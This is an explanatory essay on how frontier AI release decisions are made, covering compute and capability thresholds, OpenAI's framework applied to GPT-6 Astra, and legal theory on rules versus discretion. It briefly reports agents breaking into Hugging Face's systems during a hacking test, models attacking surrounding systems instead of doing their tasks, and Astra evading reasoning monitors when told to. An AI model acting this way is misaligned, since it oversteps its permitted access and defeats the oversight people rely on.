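# Rule-based and discretionary thresholds for releasing frontier AI systems

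## The decision to release a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the companies that build them. A model that can draft a letter or debug a program may also be able to find security flaws in a web browser or correct mistakes in laboratory work with viruses. Before a developer lets outsiders use such a model, someone, usually an employee of the developer, has to decide whether it is safe enough. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve companies that had published safety policies for their frontier models by December 2025. Nine of them had stated conditions under which they would hold a model back (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025).

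### Forms of release

A model consists mainly of its weights, or parameters, which are the billions of numbers that training sets. Forms of release differ mostly in who has a copy of the weights.

In a limited release, the developer makes the model available only to selected users or organisations. In a general release, it makes the model available to the public. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let people send requests through an app or an API, an interface that connects other companies' software to the model. Or it can publish the weights, making the model open-weight, so that anyone can download and run it.

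Developers often move from one form of release to the next. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, in stages, starting with smaller versions. Six months in, it planned to release the largest version, with 1,558 million parameters, within a few months, but said that misuse of the already released 774-million-parameter version might change the plan. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations, with paying subscribers and API developers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A developer can also split one model into two products, as Anthropic did in June 2026 with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5, the version for general use, came with additional safeguards that block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

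While the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can tighten a filter, close an account or withdraw the model altogether. It loses this control once it publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them has a complete copy and can pass it on or retrain it so that it no longer refuses anything. Those copies keep working even if the developer takes down its download page. According to *Beyond Release* (2025), a paper on access to generative AI, developers keep models closed partly because they cannot monitor downloaded models and have less power to intervene or revoke access.

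Solaiman (2025), in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, points out that an open-weight model is useless to someone without the hardware to run it, while a closed model with a simple interface can reach a mass public, including bad actors. Publishing a model's weights may well put it in fewer hands than offering it through a free chat window, but publication cannot be reversed.

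### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A threshold is a preset point beyond which a model gets closer scrutiny or stronger protection, or is not released. Developers and lawmakers mostly discuss three kinds.

A compute threshold is a cutoff based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For instance, a law might apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

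A capability threshold is a limit defined by what a model can do or help a person do. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, gives the example of a model that provides clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. Aviation regulators, for example, set a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

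Thresholds that are easier to measure are less closely tied to harm. A developer can count training operations, but better data and model designs raise capability without increasing the count, so *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends compute only as a first filter. A risk threshold addresses harm directly, but it requires an estimate of how often failures occur, and frontier AI lacks a long failure record like aviation's. Companies have mostly chosen capability thresholds, which fall between the two. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler and colleagues (2024) observed that where companies had defined which systems were too risky to release, they had done so by capability.

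### From training to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's release procedure. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was already rewriting it by August 2026. The 2025 version still governed the release of Astra a few weeks later, which makes Astra a convenient case to follow from start to finish.

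Training comes first, and the company alone decides when to start or stop it. A model can do damage at this stage, before any customer uses it. In 2026, OpenAI agents working through a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Although Astra was not involved, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, and did not restart one large run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

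Staff then run automated capability tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one test of 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Based on a study with 36 virologists, OpenAI set the indicative threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored about 56%. On another test, which involves fixing published laboratory protocols, it scored about 41%, below the indicative threshold of 54%.

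Astra passed the line on three of four such tests, but on one of them only after OpenAI counted refusals to answer as correct answers, and two of the three may have become too easy to be informative. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as having reached "High" in biology, the lower of its two capability thresholds. The evidence in cybersecurity was less ambiguous. During expert-led trials, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into an attack that took control of the underlying machine. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the upper threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, makes these findings. It reads a Capabilities Report and can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper study. Under the framework, its finding is informed by test scores but also rests on "holistic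 judgment".

Then staff test the safeguards, the measures that reduce the harm a model can cause. Some change the model itself, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. Others include filters, monitoring of use, limiting access to people the developer trusts, and security against theft of the weights. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts written to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a second test, the company planted tempting targets around tasks that were very hard or impossible, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its work. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI also reported in the system card that Astra sometimes succeeded when testers instructed it to evade the monitors that read its reasoning.

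The results go into a Safeguards Report, which must assess residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Developers generally describe this risk in words. Anthropic, in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low", and attributed the change to uncertainty after recent incidents. OpenAI's test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Neither phrase specifies a probability, so two careful people could read the same report and disagree about whether the model passes.

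The Safety Advisory Group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger safeguards or a narrower release. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and accepts the residual risk on the company's behalf. Leadership appoints the group's members and may decide without waiting for them. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse the outcome. All of these people answer to OpenAI. The company delayed parts of Astra's release for several weeks, announced on 1 September 2026 that the safeguards were sufficient, and released the model two days later. It reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers.

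Monitoring begins once people are using the model. For Astra, automated classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and can halt a task. Staff investigate suspicious accounts and newly discovered tricks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, adds a procedure for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. A developer of an open-weight model can do very little of this because it never sees the requests.

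Governments can take part at several of these points, for example by testing models before release. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, agreed to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic have had similar agreements since 2024. Under a June 2026 executive order, the director of the National Security Agency determines which models count as covered frontier models, meaning models with advanced cyber capabilities. The law firm Pillsbury describes a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before other trusted partners receive it. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) stresses that the order creates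 no power to license or pre-approve models.

Legislators can also regulate how a company decides whether to release a model, while leaving the decision itself to the company. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and signatories to the European Union's code of practice commit to defining measurable risk tiers.

### Marginal risk

The decision also depends on marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to that already posed by other available models and tools. If a free open-weight model already gives attackers the same help, releasing a second model with the same abilities adds little risk, so withholding it protects few people.

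OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It may do so only if it has rigorously confirmed the facts, overall risk does not rise meaningfully, it publicly admits the change, and its safeguards stay stricter than the rival's. The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom.

Comparing each new model with those already available may not prevent risk from building up gradually. If every developer uses last month's releases as its baseline, ten releases can each add a little risk and together add a great deal, without anyone having approved the total. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. OpenAI uses one for its "High" threshold in biology, which compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Its framework therefore uses a fixed baseline to judge what a model can do, but a baseline that changes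 as other models are released to judge how much protection it needs.

### The two errors

Whoever decides can go wrong by releasing a dangerous model or by holding back a safe one.

The harm from releasing a dangerous model falls mostly on people outside the company, many of whom have never used the product. OpenAI's framework concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The developer would face lawsuits and disgrace, but it could hardly compensate for a loss of that size.

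Holding back a safe model deprives the developer of revenue and other people of the model's benefits. Security defenders, for example, could miss flaws that Astra would have helped them find, leaving those flaws open to whoever finds them next. Excessive safeguards cause similar but milder harm. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes block legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity, and expected them to get in users' way more at launch than it ultimately intended. These losses are spread across many people, most of whom will never know about them.

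The decision to release a model depends partly on who makes it, because developers and officials may weigh the risks differently from society as a whole. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *H* the harm from releasing it if it is, and *B* the benefit lost by holding it back if it is not. Release has the lower expected loss when *pH* < (1 − *p*)*B*, that is, when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *H*). If *H* is 999 times *B*, the cut-off is one in a thousand. Suppose, for illustration, that the developer bears half of *B* but only a tenth of *H*. Its private cut-off is then about one in 200, so it would release models up to about five times as likely to be dangerous as society should accept. An official may be too cautious, since the public blames officials far more readily for disasters than for useful products that never appeared. Nobody knows *p* or *H* with any confidence, so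 either bias could easily affect the decision.

Mistaken release decisions also differ in how far they can be reversed. A developer that wrongly holds a model back can release it a month later and lose only that month. If it wrongly releases a hosted model, it can withdraw the model but cannot undo harm already done. Once it publishes a model's weights, it cannot correct the mistake at all, so the case for caution is strongest there.

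Better tests would reduce both the number of dangerous models released and the number of safe models withheld. With existing tests, a stricter threshold means fewer dangerous releases but more safe models withheld, and a looser one means the opposite. Whoever sets the threshold must also decide how much of the release decision to settle and publish before the model exists. OpenAI published its definition of "Critical" more than a year before any of its models met it, then relied on judgement to decide that Astra met it and that the safeguards were good enough. A company or government could fix much more than that in advance, including the test scores and the required safeguards, or it could fix nothing and judge each model individually.

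## Rules, standards and discretion

Lawyers debated how much of a decision to fix in advance long before frontier AI models existed. Their examples were mostly speeding drivers and police officers, but their vocabulary also works well for decisions about releasing models. The main problem is that different writers use the same words for different things.

### When a test gets its content

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Kaplow (1992) distinguished rules from standards by when the law's requirements are worked out. Lawmakers do this before people act if the law is a rule, while a court or an official does it afterwards if the law is a standard. For example, a ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. A court applying either ban has to find out how fast the car was going, but under the standard it must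 also decide how fast was too fast.

For AI, "do not release a model that scores above 31% on this virology test" would be a rule, and "do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk" would be a standard. An official's review before release is harder to classify, because the release has not happened yet. But by then the developer has chosen the training data, spent the money and built the safeguards. If the official decides only then what counts as safe enough, the decision comes too late to guide those choices, and the test works as a standard.

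People who write rules generalise about cases they have not seen, so a rule covers some harmless cases (lawyers call it over-inclusive) and misses some harmful ones (under-inclusive). For example, a compulsory retirement age for airline pilots grounds some fit 66-year-olds and lets some unfit 50-year-olds keep flying.

OpenAI's biology tests for GPT-6 Astra show how much a model's classification can depend on how a rule is drafted. Astra passed three of the four tests, so a binding rule that required all four passes for a "High" classification would have excluded it, while one that required a single pass would have included it. Neither rule would have let staff take their doubts about the tests into account.

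The legal scholar Sunstein (1995), in *Problems with Rules*, took these failures seriously but did not conclude that officials should abandon rules, because he thought "rulelessness" had problems of its own. His suggestions included accepting that officials and citizens may legitimately soften rules, and preferring rules that allocate entitlements and leave the outcome to private bargaining, as tradable pollution permits do. The second suggestion is poorly suited to catastrophic risk. It matters little which factory emits a given tonne of sulphur dioxide, but few people would want developers to trade the right to release a dangerous model.

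Kaplow partially answered the complaint that rules are over- and under-inclusive. How well a law fits the cases depends on how detailed it is, not on when its content is decided. Lawmakers can write a rule with fifty exceptions, and a reviewer can apply a standard by looking only at a model's size. This is correct, but drafters have to know which exceptions are needed, and they can't write one for a capability that nobody has seen. Frontier AI regulators lack knowledge more than they lack drafting time, so the objection to rules still has considerable force.

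### What discretion leaves open

"Discretion" is the most ambiguous of the three words. In *The Model of Rules*, Dworkin (1967) distinguished three meanings while arguing against the view that judges are free to make new law whenever no rule settles a case. In his example, a sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol has discretion in a weak sense, because he needs judgement to work out who they are. If the order is to take any five men, he has discretion in a strong sense, because the choice is left to him. An official whose decision nobody can overturn, such as an umpire, has discretion in a second weak sense.

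Someone with strong discretion can still use it badly. A sergeant ordered to choose five men behaves badly if he picks the five he dislikes, even though he has obeyed the order.

When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, it has weak discretion. The words require judgement but also bind the group, so a critic could argue that it had misapplied them. A minister who could block any model, with no criteria for doing so, would have strong discretion. A critic could call the minister's decision foolish but could hardly call it a mistake about what the law required. The strong sense is more useful for comparing release decisions. In this sense, discretion is the power to choose an outcome that no rule or standard settles in advance, while someone who applies a standard is exercising judgement. The border between the two is blurry,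 because a standard such as "appropriate in the circumstances", with no past decisions to guide its use, may leave an official about as free as no standard at all.

Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, used a broader definition in *Discretionary Justice* (1969). On his definition, officials have discretion if the "effective limits" on their power still allow them to choose. The choice can be to do nothing, as when a police officer decides not to make an arrest or a government agency never gets round to testing a model. The limits also have to be effective. If a company promises to hold back any model that scores above a certain number, but no outsider can see the scores, Dworkin would say that the promise binds the company. Davis would consider whether anyone could make the company keep it, and would probably conclude that the company has discretion.

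Davis wanted officials to get rid of only the discretion they did not need and to control the rest in three ways. Legislators and agencies can confine it by setting outer limits. Officials can structure it by publishing their policies, giving reasons and following their own precedents. Someone else can check it by reviewing their decisions.

*Facts, Policy, and Discretion*, a 2026 article in the *UC Davis Law Review*, uses three case studies from criminal justice to argue that an official can decide by policy and still exercise discretion. It rejects the objection that discretion means looking at the facts of each case, so an official who decides by policy has stopped exercising it. A discretionary decision needs a reason, and any reason depends on something broader than the case itself. An official who could consider only the particular facts would have to decide arbitrarily. This argument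 seems right, and if it is, a regulator with discretion over AI releases could announce how it intended to use that discretion and still have it.

### Four separate questions

People who argue about "rules versus discretion" in AI tend to mean four different things: whether the test is precise, whether it is public, who applies it, and whether anyone can review the result. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 2012) separates two questions that people often confuse, how finely a law distinguishes between kinds of behaviour and when it gets that level of detail. Publicity, the choice of decision-maker and review are separate matters, and a test can do well on one and badly on the others.

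| Test | Precise? | Public? | Who applies it? | Can anyone review the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A secret numerical benchmark | Yes | No | The agency that holds it | Only people with access to the benchmark |
| "Unreasonable risk" in California's SB 1047 | No | Yes | The developer, then the state's Attorney General and the courts | Yes, a court |
| A published score that its author may waive | Yes, until the author waives it | Yes | The author | Only if someone else has power over the waiver |

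A secret benchmark, such as the classified one behind US decisions on covered frontier models, counts as a rule on Kaplow's definition if the agency fixes it before seeing the model. But it gives developers no guidance, because they cannot consult it while they build. Its remaining benefit is consistency, which outsiders have to take on trust because the agency could change the threshold unnoticed after seeing a result. Unless an inspector or a court holds a dated copy, outsiders cannot distinguish a secret rule from discretion. The best argument for secrecy is that developers find it harder to game a test they cannot see.

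SB 1047 had the opposite combination, with rules to define which models and harms it covered and a standard to decide whether a developer could release a model. California's legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. It would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Until 2027, it would have applied mainly to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Critical harms included mass casualties from biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

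It did not define "unreasonable", but it listed considerations that would bear on whether a developer had taken reasonable care, including the quality of its safety protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with other developers' protocols. None was conclusive. Lawyers could also have drawn on negligence law, in which American courts often weigh the burden of a precaution against the probability and size of the harm it would prevent. But no court had decided a case about a language model that helped someone build a weapon.

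In most areas of law, this sort of vagueness decreases over time. Once courts have ruled on enough cases of drivers going too fast in the rain, people have a fair idea of what "excessive speed" means in those conditions, and the standard becomes close to a rule. Catastrophes involving AI will hopefully be rare, so courts would have had few chances to clarify "unreasonable risk", and it could have stayed vague for decades.

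Industry critics complained that the bill was vague, but in his veto message, Newsom mainly criticised its precise part, the cut-off based on size and cost. He objected that the cut-off would miss smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, and could give the public a false sense of security. His stated objections were to an under-inclusive rule, and they would have applied equally if the bill's most famous phrase, which was a standard, had been a number.

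The waivable score is the hardest of the three cases to classify. Say a company publishes a limit of 50% on some test and lets its chief executive waive it. If a model scores 40%, the rule permits its release. If it scores 60%, the chief executive decides whether to release it. If nothing governs the waiver, the limit holds only when the chief executive doesn't want to exceed it, so the company has strong discretion. A company that can rewrite the limit whenever it likes is in much the same position. OpenAI, by contrast, sets conditions for relaxing its safeguards after a rival's dangerous release, so it is applying a standard to itself. Publishing a limit still helps even when the company can waive it freely, because outsiders can see that the company has departed from it and ask why.

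### The costs of deciding early and deciding late

Kaplow's main argument is about who works out what the law should require, and when. Lawmakers who write a rule do this work at the start, which makes rules harder to write than standards. A standard leaves the work to the people who want to comply, who must guess what a court will say, probably with a lawyer's help, and to the court, which must settle the question again in each case. So the more often a situation comes up, the stronger the case for a rule. Millions of people drive every day, so setting a speed limit once takes far less work than deciding the proper speed for each driver. If a situation is rare and different each time, lawmakers who write a detailed rule will spend most of their effort on questions that never come up.

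Few companies release frontier AI models, and each release differs from the last, which favours standards over rules. But a developer makes many more safety decisions than releases. It may test a model repeatedly during training, and staff must decide each time whether the result is good enough. Setting a rule once could save much of this work, which would weaken the case for standards.

Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to comply with a rule when they can easily find out what it requires. They cannot follow a standard as closely if they learn its content only after they act. A developer that knows the required safeguards two years ahead can design for them, but if it first learns them from an official in the week before launch, it can only delay or argue.

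Sunstein (2006), in *Problems with Minimalism*, found it hard to justify a general preference for deciding case by case. He examined this preference in the work of Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who favoured narrow rulings tied closely to the facts. Such rulings have a reputation for modesty because they don't decide cases that have not come up, but this leaves other people with the burden of working out the next case, and they may make more errors in total than they would under a cruder rule. Sunstein did not think a general presumption in favour of either approach could settle the choice between rules and case-by-case decisions.

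What is left is to compare the errors and the costs in a given setting. Here is an example with invented numbers. Of 100 models, five are dangerous. Developers who follow a published rule release one of the five and wrongly hold back 15 safe models. A reviewer who examines each model individually lets no dangerous model through but wrongly holds back 25 safe ones, and each review costs *c*. Let *H* be the cost of missing a dangerous model and *D* the cost of wrongly holding back a safe one. Then:

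- the rule costs *H* + 15*D*
- review costs 25*D* + 100*c*

Review is cheaper when *H* is greater than 10*D* + 100*c*. The reviewer holds back ten more safe models than the rule would and costs 100*c* to employ, and the one extra dangerous model has to be worth at least that much to catch. (Writing the rule would also cost something. Adding that cost to the rule's side makes review look a little better, and the difference matters most when there are few models to spread it over.)

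If *D* is $100 million and *c* is $5 million, the break-even value of *H* is $1.5 billion. OpenAI's framework is concerned with harms of hundreds of billions of dollars, but most dangerous models would not cause a catastrophe every time someone released one, so *H* depends on the probability of a catastrophe as well as its size. If a dangerous model has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of damage, *H* is $2 billion and review is better. If the chance is 0.5%, *H* is $1 billion and the rule is better. Nobody can currently tell a 1% chance from a 0.5% chance, so this sort of calculation can't settle the matter, but it helps show which assumptions matter.

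The most important assumption is the quality of the reviewer. In the table, only the reviewer changes, while *D*, *c* and the rule stay the same.

| Reviewer | Dangerous models missed | Safe models held back | Review is cheaper than the rule when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0 | 25 | *H* is above $1.5 billion |
| Biased towards caution | 0 | 60 | *H* is above $5 billion |
| Biased towards release | 2 | 5 | *H* is below $500 million |
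| Inconsistent, misses each dangerous model 10% of the time | 0.5 on average | 25 | *H* is above $3 billion |
| Inconsistent, misses each dangerous model 20% of the time | 1 on average | 25 | Never |

A reviewer who leans towards release reverses the result. Two misses bring a loss of 2*H*, so this reviewer beats the rule only when the loss from missing a dangerous model is fairly small, which is when society least needs a reviewer. A company reviewing its own product is likely to lean this way, while an official is more likely to lean towards caution, which only raises the break-even point.

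Inconsistency does damage even when a reviewer is unbiased. The rule catches four out of five dangerous models. If a reviewer also averages four out of five, missing the fifth when tired or rushed, review has lost the only advantage that justified its extra expense and the extra safe models it holds back. Even an expert reviewer therefore has to reliably catch more dangerous models than the rule does.

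The rule's error counts can also change. Suppose the rule is made strict enough to stop every dangerous model, but now holds back 40 safe ones. Neither approach then misses a dangerous model, so *H* no longer affects the comparison, and review costs less as long as *c* is below 0.15*D*, or $15 million. Or suppose, following Kaplow's point about behaviour, that developers read the original rule early and cheaply redesign ten of the 15 safe models it would have held back. The break-even value of *H* then rises from $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion. Developers might also learn to pass the test without making their models safer, in which case the rule would miss more than one dangerous model.

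### Moving from principles to rules

These costs change as people learn more, so the best approach for the first few years of regulation may not be the best one later. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) makes this case. It compares high-level principles, such as requiring AI systems to be safe and secure, with specific rules, such as requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities using a named protocol. Its "principles" are close to what Kaplow called standards, but it places principles and rules on a spectrum of specificity and focuses less on timing than he did. Specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier and cheaper to enforce than principles, but they go out of date sooner and encourage box-ticking.

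"From Principles to Rules" recommends that policymakers begin with principles, have regulators closely oversee how developers comply, and urgently build up the regulators' own expertise. It says the approach should probably become more rule-based over time. This advice assumes that the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are still new, and that developers are best placed to improve them.

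The assumption about poorly understood risks has held up well. The Hugging Face breach happened before any release, so a threshold that applied only to releases would not have covered it, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework within about a year and a half of publishing it. Knowledge has improved more in some areas than in others. Astra's browser attack was direct evidence of what the model could do, while its biology scores were much harder to interpret. A lawmaker could write a fairly specific capability rule for cyberattacks today, but writing one for biology might prove to be a mistake.

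Since 2024, safety practices have become common enough among developers to support rules about procedure, such as testing before release, publishing the results and reporting serious incidents. California's Senate Bill 53, the law on safety frameworks, has no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Lawmakers now specify more of the process a company must follow in deciding whether to release a model, but place fewer limits on the decision itself. This approach is defensible because nobody has yet shown how to quantify residual risk reliably, though it also leaves companies with the most freedom.

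The assumption about developers confuses ability with motive. Developers know most about their own models and can run experiments that outsiders cannot, so they are well placed to invent safeguards. But they bear only part of the harm from a bad release, so they are not well placed to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Schuett and co-authors paired principles with close oversight for this reason. Governments have so far supplied much less oversight than the proposal called for. In the United States, government testing before release still depends on the developers' agreement.

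Without that oversight, the case for starting with principles is much weaker. In the worked example, this would be like choosing case-by-case review and assigning it to the reviewer who leans towards release. In Davis's terms, the limits on the company's power are not effective. A regulator that cannot yet provide expert reviewers might do better with a crude rule than with a sound principle that only the developer interprets.

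Davis suggested that agencies that did not know enough to write good rules could decide individual cases, publish the decisions with reasons, and generalise once a pattern appeared. Developers' system cards already describe some cases that could inform such rules. For example, OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers on one of Astra's biology tests. Almost every new model will raise the narrow technical question of whether to do this, and a regulator could settle it by rule now, long before anyone agrees on how much risk is acceptable.

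## How published thresholds are written

Lawmakers and developers have fixed part of the release decision in advance by publishing thresholds. Lawmakers have mostly based theirs on the number of operations used to train a model, while developers have mostly described what a dangerous model could do. Almost nobody has published a maximum acceptable probability of harm. The exact wording of these thresholds determines how much is left to decide later.

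### Compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that chips perform during training. A general-purpose model above the threshold counts as posing "systemic risk" unless the developer successfully argues otherwise. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

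California's Senate Bill 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, as SB 1047 did before it. Every developer of a model above the threshold must publish some information about it and report serious incidents. Only a developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. Revenue is a reasonable guide to how much compliance work a company can afford, but a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A start-up with rich investors and few customers could train the same model as a large rival without having to publish or follow a safety framework. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages these risks for years. New York and Illinois have already adopted similar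 frameworks, so other states could copy a poorly chosen threshold.

The number itself is easy to work out. For a standard language model, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes:

6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

That total is just above the European threshold and about an eighth of the Californian one. A developer can calculate it before training starts, so it knows early which duties it will have. Under SB 53 it must also count the compute used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward).

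The sum measures how much computation went into training, which is only loosely related to what the model learned. If a better training method produced the same abilities with a third of the operations, the model in the example would need only 4 × 10²⁴ and would fall below the European line, although it would be just as dangerous. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, which passes on many of the stronger model's abilities using far less computation. The Frontier Model Forum noted in its brief on thresholds that a compute line can miss small, harmful models while giving evaluators too many large, harmless ones to assess.

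Training-compute thresholds don't count the computation used when a model runs. A user can let a finished model reason for longer about a problem, or have it try many times and keep the best result. Neither method changes the model's weights or its training total. If a model breaks into a certain kind of system in 2% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Repetition helps most where an attacker can see at once whether an attempt worked, as in hacking, and much less where each attempt takes weeks in a laboratory. OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem in its 2025 Preparedness Framework, writing that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before.

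Both laws use their compute thresholds only to identify developers that owe further duties, so a badly placed threshold leads to an unnecessary evaluation or a missed one. These weaknesses would be far more serious if either law used its threshold to forbid a release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends roughly the same role for compute as the laws give it. OpenAI separates the two purposes. Its Frontier Governance Framework covers the models identified by the legal compute thresholds, while its Preparedness Framework covers any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous capability, however little training that took.

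### Capability thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of cyber capability. A model reaches "High" if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The definition lists two ways a model could do this, which are automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" and automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". The list begins with "including", so a model that removed the bottlenecks in another way would also qualify.

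A model reaches "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with the help of tools, it can find and develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" and "without human intervention". The second is that, when told only a "high level" goal, it can plan a "novel" kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

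A few of these terms are close to factual. For example, it is usually possible to establish whether a software maker already knew about a flaw. Most of the others require judgement.

| Words | Level | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| "existing bottlenecks" | High | Which steps slow attackers down today, and how much of the delay has to go |
| "reasonably hardened" | High | Whether an ordinary company's patched network is enough, or only something like a bank's |
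| "operationally relevant" | High | Whether a real attacker would bother with the flaw |
| "functional" | Critical | Whether an exploit has to work every time or once in fifty tries |
| "all severity levels" | Critical | Whether a model that finds only the gravest flaws falls short |
| "many" | Critical | Whether three systems are enough, or thirty, and out of how many tested |
| "hardened" | Critical | Which defences a target must have, and whether they must be up to date |
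| "critical systems" | Critical | Whether a web browser counts, or only things like power-grid controls |
| "without human intervention" | Critical | Whether choosing the target or restarting a stuck run counts as help |
| "novel" | Critical | Whether a new combination of old techniques is new |
| "high level" | Critical | How much detail the instructions may contain |

OpenAI could make some of these words precise, for instance by replacing "many" with "at least five of these twenty systems". But vendors would patch the listed systems, and later models might find the answers in their training data, so someone would have to keep updating the list. Vague wording lasts longer, as when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) repeated the framework's April 2025 definition of "Critical" almost word for word sixteen months later.

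Small changes in such wording can change which models meet a threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had met its "Critical" threshold, which it described as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". A model that needed human help every few hours would fit this description, but arguably not the formal definition's "without human intervention". The description also left out the formal requirements about severity levels and critical systems. OpenAI was probably simplifying for a general audience, and the formal definition still stood. But an outsider trying to hold the company to its threshold would want to know which version its staff had in mind.

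The choice of verb can also leave a gap in what a threshold covers. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 post, Zach Stein-Perlman called the "High" cyber threshold "pretty vague" and objected to its reliance on "automating". A model might make human hackers enormously more productive before it could replace them. "High" also covers other ways of removing bottlenecks, so a cautious reader could still apply it to such a model, but others could cite the word "automating" as a reason not to.

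A definition also needs a rule for cases of doubt. In August 2026 OpenAI raised its precautions because it could not rule out that a model had reached "Critical", and its Frontier Governance Framework describes treating earlier models the same way. Vague words such as "many" make it hard to prove whether a model has reached a threshold, so they make caution more likely if the company must rule the capability out, and release more likely if it must prove the capability is present. Neither definition includes such a rule, though it may well matter more than any single word in the table.

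OpenAI has written one capability threshold with numbers in it. A model is "Critical" for AI self-improvement if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI's framework gives the step from o1 to its successor o3 as an example of a generation, and four weeks as an example of the shortened time. OpenAI could write this threshold because it can measure against its own past progress. However, nobody can apply the test until several months of very fast progress have passed, which OpenAI acknowledges by calling it a "lagging indicator". OpenAI also gives an earlier warning sign, "a superhuman research-scientist agent", but this is much harder to recognise.

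Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, uses thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. In version 3.0, from September 2025, a model reached the cyber level once it gave enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. "Enough", "high-impact" and "severe" all require judgement, but "expected harm" requires the most. Testers could watch a model perform the feat described in OpenAI's "Critical" definition, but they can't observe expected harm, because it depends on who the attackers are, how many there are, and what they would have managed without the model. Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, so this capability threshold comes close to being a risk threshold without a numerical limit.

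In April 2026, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added a further set of thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, in some domains. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed them but found that the framework still relied on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

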